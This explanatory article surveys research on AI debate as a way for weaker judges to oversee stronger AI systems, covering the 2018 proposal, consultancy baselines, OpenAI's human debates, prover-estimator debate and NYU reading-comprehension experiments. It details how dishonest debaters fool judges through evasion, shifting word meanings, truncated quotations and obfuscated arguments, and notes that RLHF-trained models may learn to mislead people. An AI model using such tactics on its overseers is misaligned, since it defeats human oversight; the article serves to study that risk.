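# How human judges of AI debates are misled by persuasive but wrong arguments

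## How AI debate works and what its human judge has to do

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisor cannot answer alone. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads their arguments and picks one answer. The judge knows less about the question than the debaters. Researchers class the method under scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems that know more or reason better than the people overseeing them.

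The judge's feedback matters because developers train AI systems on it. A system rewarded whenever a judge accepts its answer will learn to produce answers and arguments that judges accept. If judges mostly accept correct answers, training pushes the system towards correct answers, but it may also push the system towards any kinds of argument that persuade judges to accept wrong ones.

### The 2018 proposal

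Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe debate as a game. Two debaters see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following a simple instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing. The verdict also determines the debaters' rewards, which are zero-sum, so one side gains what the other loses. Developers now train on versions of this rule. For example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gave one side a reward of r, its share of a model judge's votes, and the other side 1 − r.

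A single model can play both sides, which keeps the opponents equally strong. After training, the system can answer without a debate, because it has learned which answers it could defend.

The debates can be short because each follows a single line of argument. In the proposal's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater picks the objection most likely to win, so if both are good at the game, the line of argument the judge sees is also evidence about how the others would have gone.

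Irving and colleagues formalized this idea by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm H, which outputs 1 to accept and 0 to reject. A judge working alone computes H(q) for a question q. A judge who checks a proposed answer x can settle any question of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1", which corresponds to the complexity class NP. If an opponent may then make any reply y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1", meaning that the first debater has an answer that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues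 offered the result only as an analogy. A mathematician proving the theorem can choose H to suit the problem, but a real debate has to rely on human judges with whatever weaknesses they have.

The proposal also addresses the worry that training systems to be as convincing as possible may teach them to deceive. It reports that attempts to fix this seemed to make the method worse. Rewarding both debaters for honesty, for example, would require a definition of honesty that nobody has, and debaters who no longer compete could agree on the same lie. The method therefore has to rely on an opponent with a reason to expose a lie and a judge who recognises when it has been exposed.

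### What the judge has to notice

The method depends on one premise, which the 2018 paper states as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The hope was that, if this premise holds, two well-trained debaters would both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they could, because a lie would lose. The paper presents the premise as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

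Suppose the question is why a town closed its old bridge, and the judge cannot read the council's records. The dishonest debater, who defends the wrong answer, blames flood damage and quotes a March entry recording that the flood cracked the eastern pier. The honest debater says the town ran out of money for upkeep and quotes a June entry in which engineers declare the repaired pier safe, five months before the bridge closed. The dishonest debater replies that nobody disputes the crack, and that no responsible council would keep traffic on a cracked pier.

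Both quotations are genuine. The judge has to notice that the June entry comes after the March entry and undercuts it, and that the last reply returns to the crack without addressing the inspection. A judge who misses the order of the dates, or who favors the debater who sounds more worried about safety, picks the flood, and the honest debater loses despite having found the refutation. The premise therefore assumes both that debaters can find the flaw in a lie and that judges can tell a refutation from a reply that only sounds like one.

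To win, a debater needs to show a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made. Without this rule, a short debate could not stand in for a long one. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find the rule odd. If a debater makes a stirring point and a dull one, and the opponent shows that the dull one is misleading, the judge may still believe the stirring one. They also pointed to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes instead of by its logic. If the judge starts with a wrong belief, an honest debater may have to argue from premises the judge rejects.

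### Testing debate on questions with known answers

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up, but researchers cannot tell whether a judge chose correctly on such questions. They therefore test debate on questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They also usually assign each debater an answer, which the 2018 rules did not do, so that one debater must defend a wrong answer. If honest debaters beat even the best liars under these conditions, honesty is the winning strategy.

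*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists what a test of debate requires. The wrong answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the word limit must be too short for either to write out a complete proof. The judge must be able to check something, because if two people argue over a coin toss that only they saw, a third person has no reason to believe either. The judge must also have no way to identify the liar except through the arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), for example, the judge saw neither debater's speech until both had submitted, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write.

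The most common way to make the debaters better informed than the judge is to let only the debaters read a text, a setup known as information asymmetry. The questions usually come from QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is little help to the judge. The debaters may show the judge short excerpts. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), software marked an excerpt as verified if it matched the story word for word, and the judges were told to trust no other quotations. The debater cannot have made up a verified quote, but it can still mislead the judge, as in the cracked pier example.

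Other researchers choose judges who don't know the subject, instead of hiding information from them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) picked ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. They wrote ten narrower questions on each and had copies of one AI model debate the questions before non-expert judges. This is closer to the situation for which Irving and colleagues designed debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that future systems will probably surpass people in both reasoning and factual knowledge, and that a hidden story models only a narrow part of that gap. However, researchers have less control over what non-expert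 judges know, since some will happen to know the answer.

In every set-up, the main measure is judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that pick the correct answer. In many studies, judges also state how confident they are, which lets researchers measure calibration, or how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. Of the verdicts a well-calibrated judge gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Calibration matters for training because developers could discard low-confidence verdicts, but this protects them only if the mistakes are concentrated among those verdicts.

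People will report their real confidence only if they lose something by exaggerating. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by log₂(p), where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. If a judge privately believes one answer at 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of about −0.88, while reporting 99% to look decisive gives about −2.0, because a confident error lowers the score so much.

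### Debate against guessing, the lone judge and the single adviser

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little unless we know how accurate the judge would have been without the debate. Guessing between two answers gives 50%. A higher score shows that the judge had some information, but it may have come from the judge's prior knowledge or the wording of the two answers.

To find out whether a debate helped, researchers have to know how well the judge does without it. Khan and colleagues gave some judges only the question and the two answers. Carro and colleagues asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate, using the first answer as a baseline. Debate can beat the baseline much more easily when the experimenters have hidden a story from the judge than when the judge can see everything relevant. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable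 Oversight Mechanisms*, objected that when a story is hidden, a judge alone has less information than one who reads a debate, so debate could win just by supplying quotations.

For this reason many studies add a third condition, called consultancy, in which the judge still hears from someone who has read the story, but hears only one side. Consultancy is modelled on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to people's preferences. In RLHF, people compare pairs of outputs and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that preferred answers become more probable (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report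 that training for work that no program can check, such as creative writing or the design of experiments, still relies substantially on ratings by human experts or by other models. If the people comparing answers cannot tell true from false, the model learns to give answers that sound true, whether or not they are.

In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser. The experimenters assign the adviser an answer at random, so it argues for the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, described it as a worst-case variant of RLHF. A model trained with RLHF may learn to mislead people because misleading answers sometimes earn approval, whereas in consultancy the experimenters order it to mislead. Michael and colleagues doubled the adviser's length limits so that judges received about as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. If judges are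 still more accurate in debate, the likely reason is the presence of an opponent.

However, the random assignment makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. Accuracy in consultancy is the average of the judge's accuracy with advisers defending the correct answer and with advisers defending the wrong one. A judge who believes every adviser scores 100% with the first group and 0% with the second, for an average of 50%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues remarked that beating consultancy amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed a stronger baseline, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend and is trained to convince the judge. If truth is usually easier to argue for, such an adviser will usually choose the correct answer.

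One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments replied to Roger that the even split was deliberate. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by agreeing with everything it says, without supervising it at all. An even split lowers that baseline to 50%, so experimenters can see how much the judge learned from the exchange. This is a fair defence when the aim is to compare methods, but it leaves out a danger of ordinary use. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) observes that people who know a system is usually right may defer to it when it is wrong. Experiments in which the adviser is wrong half the time cannot measure this effect.

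Debate also differs from consultancy in two ways: the judge hears both answers defended, and hears each side attack the other. Arnesen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the two with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser responds to the other. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy comes from refutation, which the 2018 premise depends on.

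For training to favor the truth, arguing for it must be rewarded more than arguing for a falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure this difference as log p₁ − log p₂, where p₁ is the judge's belief in the correct answer after an AI argues for it and p₂ is the judge's belief in the wrong answer after an AI argues for that. With p₁ at 0.8 and p₂ at 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 in natural logarithms. If the judge's belief is 0.9 whichever answer the AI argues for, the difference is zero, and training on that judge's verdicts would not favor arguing for the truth.

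### Why the judges have to be people

Experimenters can run all of these comparisons with AI models as judges, which is cheaper and faster. But Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that machine-learning research alone could not show developers whether people are good enough judges. Debaters learn only to win, so what they learn depends on how the judge reasons, and human reasoning includes biases that can be found only by experiment. A biased judge who is willing to change course when someone points out the bias could lead debaters to make unbiased arguments, but one who gladly accepts misleading support for an existing belief would reward debaters for supplying it.

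On this view, debate makes good judges better and bad judges worse, with a threshold of ability somewhere between them. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and said that it might vary widely from question to question. They did not know whether people are above or below it.

Language models in 2019 could not hold a debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as both debaters and the judge, which would let researchers study judges without waiting for better models. They expected the findings to stay relevant as training methods changed, because people would stay the same. They also thought judging could be improved, because developers can select judges, train them, or have them work in groups.

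Their main fear was that an experiment would make debate look sound when it was not. Judges have to be tested against debaters who are good at both honest argument and lying, but human experts have seldom practised building a coherent false case. If the dishonest debater lies badly, from reluctance or lack of practice, the honest side will win often and the judges will seem better than they are.

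## The first human debates at OpenAI and arguments too complex to check (2019–2020)

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in all three roles, as Irving and Askell had proposed. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the aim as finding rules that would let a layperson reliably get correct answers from experts. They reasoned that if no rules achieved this with human experts, AI systems that know more than people would probably be hard to supervise too.

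### Physics puzzles and a target of 90%

The team took most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water, with or without a bubble. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read. It preferred physics because the concepts themselves confuse the judge, and a method for supervising advanced AI would have to cope with that kind of confusion.

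In the earliest debates, the two sides took turns writing free text, up to 350 characters at a time. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and to compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read nothing or only a single explanation, right or wrong. The workers rushed, but the debates were still unreliable when the judges were "very smart and motivated", could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task.

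The team therefore stopped looking for small statistical gains and aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. It ran debates, looked for a strategy that let the dishonest debater win, changed the rules to block that strategy and tried again. This found weaknesses quickly, but the team only listed the strategies with examples and didn't count how often each one worked. Michael and colleagues later tagged the errors in their own human debates.

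### Evasion, false framings and shifting meanings

In free-text debates, dishonest debaters often won by not answering questions. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what "varying" meant, then asked a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered, and both sides ended up repeating their best points.

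The team responded by giving debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and object to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. The next round covers only one contested objection, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and narrowest disagreement. In the team's illustration, the dishonest debater says that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The next round is about the primes up to 10. The last is about those between 5 and 10, where the dishonest debater claims there are two and the honest debater claims there is one, so the judge has only a few numbers to check.

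Dishonest debaters also won by breaking the problem down into claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked those claims did worse than one who also built a case. The new rules therefore had both debaters write their cases at the same time, before either attacked the other. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano also added to each round the question of which answer the claims supported when taken together, so the honest debater could contest the overall impression even if every claim was true.

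Narrowing the debate made it easier to exploit ambiguous words, because the judge saw each claim with little context. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air together. The ice alone does displace more water, but the tub would overflow only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they do not. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack. Honest debaters tried to explain the switch in the few characters they had, but judges did not reliably follow the explanation.

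The remedy was cross-examination. The software would save a copy of each debater whenever it made a statement, and the opponent could later question that copy. The copy would not know which part of the argument was now under attack, so it could not pick whichever meaning was easier to defend. If it said that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, the honest debater would attack the step from there to the overflow. If it said that the phrase included the air, the honest debater would attack the claim that displacement increases. If it gave different answers when asked several times, the honest debater could show the judge the contradiction.

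People can't be copied, so the human debates needed substitutes for saved copies of the debaters. A debater surprised by an answer could return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there, though this relied on good faith. The team also designed a version in which a teammate who had read only the earlier rounds answered the question. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but gave no accuracy figures for debates with and without it.

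By the end of 2020 the rules also covered stalling and exaggeration. A dishonest debater could stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, so debaters now lost a small part of their score when they chose the next topic. An honest debater who knew where the error was could regain those points by exposing it, an option unavailable to a dishonest debater with no error to expose.

When judges picked the better of two probabilities, debaters could win by exaggerating. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The exaggerated figure looks better whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters on a logarithmic rule, as Michael and colleagues later did with judges. With natural logarithms, the exaggerator scores about 0.02 more than the honest debater when the claim is true and about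 5.3 less when it is false, so exaggerating lowers the debater's score on average.

### Arguments whose error nobody can find

These rules help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's error is. While playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes found a case where the honest debater did not know. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

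Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and describe how to build one for almost any wrong answer. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The claim must also be substantial enough to support the wrong answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then asserts both that the claim is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these assertions must be wrong, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater defends each assertion the same way, so the number of claims doubles with every step. In the version Barnes and Christiano worked out in formal logic, exactly one of the final claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

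Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors and cites a test that detects non-prime numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater says that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above it. One of those two claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning something about the secret factors. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool anyone, since a judge can see that the two arguments are of very different kinds. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had studied and saw no obvious way to tell them from honest ones.

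Doubting every step a little does not help the honest debater. Suppose the dishonest debater's argument depends on 25 claims all being true, but exactly one is false. The honest debater knows that one is false but not which, and so gives each claim a 96% chance of being true. The dishonest debater says that all 25 are certain. The debate narrows to one claim, and the judge checks it. In 24 cases out of 25 the claim is true, and the dishonest debater looks right.

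Now suppose the honest debater makes a correct argument that also needs 25 claims, and the dishonest debater says that each claim has only a 96% chance of being true. The judge checks one claim and finds it true. To the judge, this looks almost the same as the previous case. A judge who began by thinking that a sound argument and one with a single error were equally likely should now put the probability that the argument is sound at 1/(1 + 0.96), or about 51%.

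The judge could try to combine the doubts. If the claims were independent and each had a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all 25 were true would be only 0.96²⁵, or about 36%, so the judge would reject the argument. But then anyone could defeat a correct 25-step argument by professing a 4% doubt about every step. If the judge dismisses doubts of 4% instead, the obfuscated argument wins. The judge could find the error by checking all 25 claims, but debate is supposed to make that unnecessary, and real arguments can be much larger. Barnes and Christiano reached about 30 claims after expanding less than half of some honest physics arguments. In those arguments, the two sides' probabilities for a final claim were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

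### Why a careful judge is not enough

Evasion and shifting meanings work because the judge loses track of something. An obfuscated argument can mislead even a judge who reads closely, has no prior opinion and isn't swayed by style, because the debate never exposes the error. Training judges to resist rhetoric would therefore not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes explained that even a judge with excellent comprehension cannot tell which of two physicists to believe when each says the other has made a mistake. The rules therefore relied on the debaters, who know which mistake is real and will give something up to have the judge look at it. When neither debater can find the mistake, the judge cannot rely on them to point it out.

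The theory has the same gap. Barnes and colleagues had shown that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Like the 2018 result, this assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistically limited debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions whose full argument is short enough for the debaters to write out.

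The experimental evidence is weaker than the logic. Barnes told AXRP that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can do this, but had built a number of such arguments and judged informally that people would get good at it with practice. An expert might also recognise an obfuscated argument by its oddly roundabout approach, but that would help only if the expert could justify the suspicion to the judge. A feel for physics gained from solving many problems is hard to convey in a debate.

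### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol in which the honest side no longer has to find the error. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and in the last round a human judges the remaining claim directly. The prover is rewarded only for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

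In the example with 25 claims and one unknown error, the estimator gives each claim a 96% probability of being true. Suppose the prover picks a claim and says that 96% is too low. Leaving aside the greater weight given to later rounds, the prover gains 0.04 if the claim is true, which happens 24 times out of 25, and loses 0.96 if it is false. The average gain is zero, so a dishonest prover who also cannot locate the error cannot expect to gain from it.

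But a dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a correct argument. It can say that exactly one of 25 true claims is false and that it does not know which. It then calls the conclusion certainly wrong while being only 4 percentage points off on any single claim, so the honest prover has little to gain by challenging it. To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the honest prover can find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

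An argument that needs all 25 claims has a ρ of 25, so errors of 4% can overturn it completely. The paper's contrasting example is a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. About a quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so its ρ is 4, and errors of 4% can change the conclusion with a probability of at most 16%. The number of training debates needed for a useful signal also depends on ρ, growing roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Over three rounds, that is 64 debates for a ρ of 4 and 15,625 for a ρ of 25.

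If the honest prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects the correct answer but still does not reward a dishonest prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for the protocol to be useful, not for it to be safe. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. That preprint had defined stability using conditional probabilities instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own.

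In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) plain-language account of their work, Barnes objected that the protocol does not solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always avoid obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that might be one, but the original problem was to do so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Barnes read the 2025 definition of stability as excluding any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected definition still gives such a proof a ρ equal to its number of steps, so the objection still applies to long proofs. How much this matters depends on how often true answers have several independent lines of support. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters at OpenAI could have used more such lines, and that the recipe for obfuscating any claim might not work in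 general.

The protocol also does not protect against a biased judge. When a reader asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable, Irving replied that systematic bias could make the judgements unsafe whichever protocol was used, and called this "a big issue".

The proof shows that a good estimator exists but does not give a practical way to train one. Its procedure for constructing the estimator needs the correct answers at every step. The estimator's allowed computation also grows as 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this is a factor of about a billion.

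Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both the prover and the estimator. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions from QuALITY, with stronger AI models in place of the human who judges the final claims. The models learned almost nothing. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, while the prover's average reward was mostly negative and its behavior barely changed. The larger models' results also fluctuated without clear improvement.

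Guan and Hou blame the result on a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. But their models may have been too weak for the task. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% at every level even though it could read the story. Guan and Hou say the result does not refute the protocol. They kept the debates shallow and did not include arguments with deliberately hidden errors, so the experiment did not test whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

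## One and two rounds of written argument, which did not help judges (2022)

The OpenAI team had set statistical comparisons aside so that it could find weaknesses in its rules quickly. A group based mainly at New York University returned to such comparisons in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They tested the simplest form of debate, with one written argument for each of two answers and no replies. They asked whether judges who read the arguments were more accurate than judges who did not.

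### Ninety seconds with a story and two arguments

The questions came from a draft of QuALITY. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had tested every question on two groups of readers. One group had 45 seconds to search the text, and the other read all of it with no time limit. Each question has four options, but a debate needs only two, so Parrish and colleagues kept the correct option and one tempting wrong one. A wrong option qualified if at least three of five timed readers had picked it, or if more than half of the untimed readers had named it the best distractor.

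Fourteen experienced freelance writers read the texts and argued for the answer options. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. For each judge who accepted the answer they defended, writers earned a bonus of $0.10 if the answer was correct and $0.50 if it was wrong. The larger bonus gave writers a reason to work hard on false cases, which Irving and Askell had feared people would argue badly. The released collection contains 2,944 arguments on 112 texts, and half of the arguments are for correct answers.

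The judges were 194 crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk. They could study the question and the two options for as long as they liked, but their disadvantage was that they then had only 90 seconds with the full text, which takes about 20 minutes to read. In one condition they saw only the story, in a second they also saw both sides' excerpts, and in a third they saw the arguments as well. Clicking on an excerpt took the judge to its place in the story. Workers rotated through the three conditions but never judged the same question twice.

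The excerpts helped, and the arguments added nothing. Judges did best with the story and excerpts and worst with the story alone, whether Parrish and colleagues counted the questions that all three judges got right or those that at least two did. They also broke accuracy down by how they had chosen the wrong option:

| Who had found the wrong option tempting | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
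|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Excerpts raised judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every row of the table. Adding arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues concluded only that the arguments had no clear effect.

Many judges probably gave the arguments little attention. The median judgment took 57 seconds with arguments, 54 seconds with excerpts alone and 69 seconds with the story alone. Two full-length arguments total about 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Judges who took only three seconds longer than those given only excerpts must have skimmed the arguments, or read them instead of looking at the story.

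Some judges ignored the arguments on purpose. Parrish and colleagues surveyed 91 workers who had completed at least ten tasks in each condition. Of these, 51 said they used the arguments, and 21 said they mistrusted and ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Workers who said they read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Ignoring both arguments protects a judge from the dishonest one, but it also means the debate cannot help.

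### How true excerpts supported a false reading

One question in the study is about *Spaceman on a Spree*, a short story by Reynolds (1963). Si Pond, the world's only trained space pilot, retires at thirty against his employers' wishes and goes out to celebrate. The question is what showed Si's humility. The correct option is that he did not realise he would count as a celebrity at the Kudos Room, a fashionable hotel bar. The wrong option is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet where his employers gave him a gold watch.

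The dishonest writer argued that Si's colleagues valued prestige and a high standard of living, while Si cared for neither and wanted only enough money for necessities. The writer supported this with three genuine excerpts. In one, his employers doubt that he has enough shares to live decently, but Si "didn't have their standards". In another, he decides that a small income is better than two or three more trips into space. In the last, Si, like generations of people given gold watches, would have preferred "something a bit more tangible" as a reward.

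In the story, that sentence continues "such as a few shares of Variable Basic". Those shares pay dividends, so Si wanted more money, and the excerpt leaves out the words that show this. He isn't humble at the banquet either. He is "grinning inwardly" as he accepts the watch, because his employers can no longer make him fly. Before going out to celebrate, he pins on his pilot's badge and reflects that a bit of prestige does no harm.

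Software that checks excerpts word for word would pass all three. A judge could have found the missing words by clicking on the excerpt, but only with a reason to suspect that something was missing. The honest writer gave none, because neither writer responded to the other's argument. The honest writer also overlooked the best evidence. When a woman at the bar admires Si's six voyages to the planets, he answers "modestly" that two of them were only to the Moon. The honest writer instead quoted Si enjoying his drink, confirming that he wears a space pin and marvelling at the woman's looks. Parrish and colleagues do not give the verdicts on this question, but a judge could reasonably have found the wrong side's excerpts more relevant.

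### Longer arguments and more excerpts

Parrish and colleagues also looked for features associated with winning. They compared how often judges chose an option when they could see the arguments with how often judges chose it from the story alone, because some options look more plausible than others before anyone argues for them.

Judges chose an option about 1.2 percentage points more often for each ten extra words in its argument. The effect was statistically significant but small. A 500-character argument has about 85 words, so if it were twice as long as its rival, judges would choose its option about five percentage points more often.

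Arguments for correct and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length, so leaning towards the longer argument did not help judges find the correct answer. Length may therefore be a misleading move, meaning a feature of an argument that wins verdicts without making the answer more likely to be correct. But the evidence is only a correlation, because the writers decided how much to write, and a longer argument may also have been more specific or better reasoned. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that lengthened one side on purpose moved verdicts 11.1 points towards that side, though this result was not significant on its own.

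The number of excerpts mattered more. Each additional excerpt went with an increase of 4.2 points when judges also saw the arguments and 2.8 points when they saw only the excerpts. Counting excerpts may be a sensible rule for a hurried judge, since a story is likely to support a true answer in more places than a false one. Parrish and colleagues did not report whether correct answers came with more excerpts, so it is unclear whether the rule helped or misled judges. A dishonest writer could still exploit the rule, as the three excerpts about Si Pond's money show.

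Word choice made no visible difference. Correct arguments that persuaded all three judges had much the same most common words as those that persuaded none, mainly words common in science fiction, such as "ship" and "planet".

### Adding counter-arguments

The lack of replies was an obvious possible reason the arguments had not helped judges, since nobody had pointed out where an excerpt was cut short. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired new freelance writers, showed them the existing arguments for both answers and asked them to attack one of the two. Writers could add further excerpts, and again earned more for successfully defending a wrong answer.

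The judging conditions were also more favorable. Thirty-two freelancers, many with experience as teachers, writers or lawyers, took part in a pilot, and the 16 most accurate went on to the main experiment. They had up to five minutes for each judgment instead of 90 seconds. Each judge answered after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, judges saw the story and the excerpts at both stages but no arguments.

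Judges answered on a seven-point scale, with three levels of confidence for each answer and an option to abstain in the middle. Under the simple bonus scheme, a fully confident judge gained $0.60 if right and lost $0.60 if wrong, while abstaining earned $0.15. Judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues had expected. In a survey after the pilot, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked seeming indecisive or thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct.

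Parrish and colleagues then made abstaining more attractive with a stricter payment scheme. A fully confident judge gained $0.45 if right and lost $0.55 if wrong, while abstaining earned $0.20. Judges now earned most on average by abstaining unless they were at least about 75% sure, compared with 60% under the simple scheme. For a judge who was 70% sure, full confidence earned an average of $0.24 under the simple scheme, which was more than abstaining earned, but only $0.15 under the stricter one, less than the $0.20 for abstaining.

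| Scheme and stage | Arguments shown | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, first judgment | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Simple, first judgment | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Simple, second judgment | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Simple, second judgment | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Stricter, first judgment | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Stricter, first judgment | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
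| Stricter, second judgment | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Stricter, second judgment | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the simple scheme, judges' first judgments were right slightly less often with arguments than without (72.8% against 74.8%) and wrong more often (20.4% against 17.1%). With arguments, judges were also more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right. None of these differences was statistically significant. With only 16 judges, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of two or three points in either direction, but these figures make a large benefit from the arguments unlikely.

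Counter-arguments barely changed the results. Under the simple scheme, accuracy went from 72.8% to 72.2%. Under the stricter scheme, it rose from 60.6% to 64.7%. But it rose almost as much among judges who saw no arguments, so the extra time and excerpts probably caused the increase.

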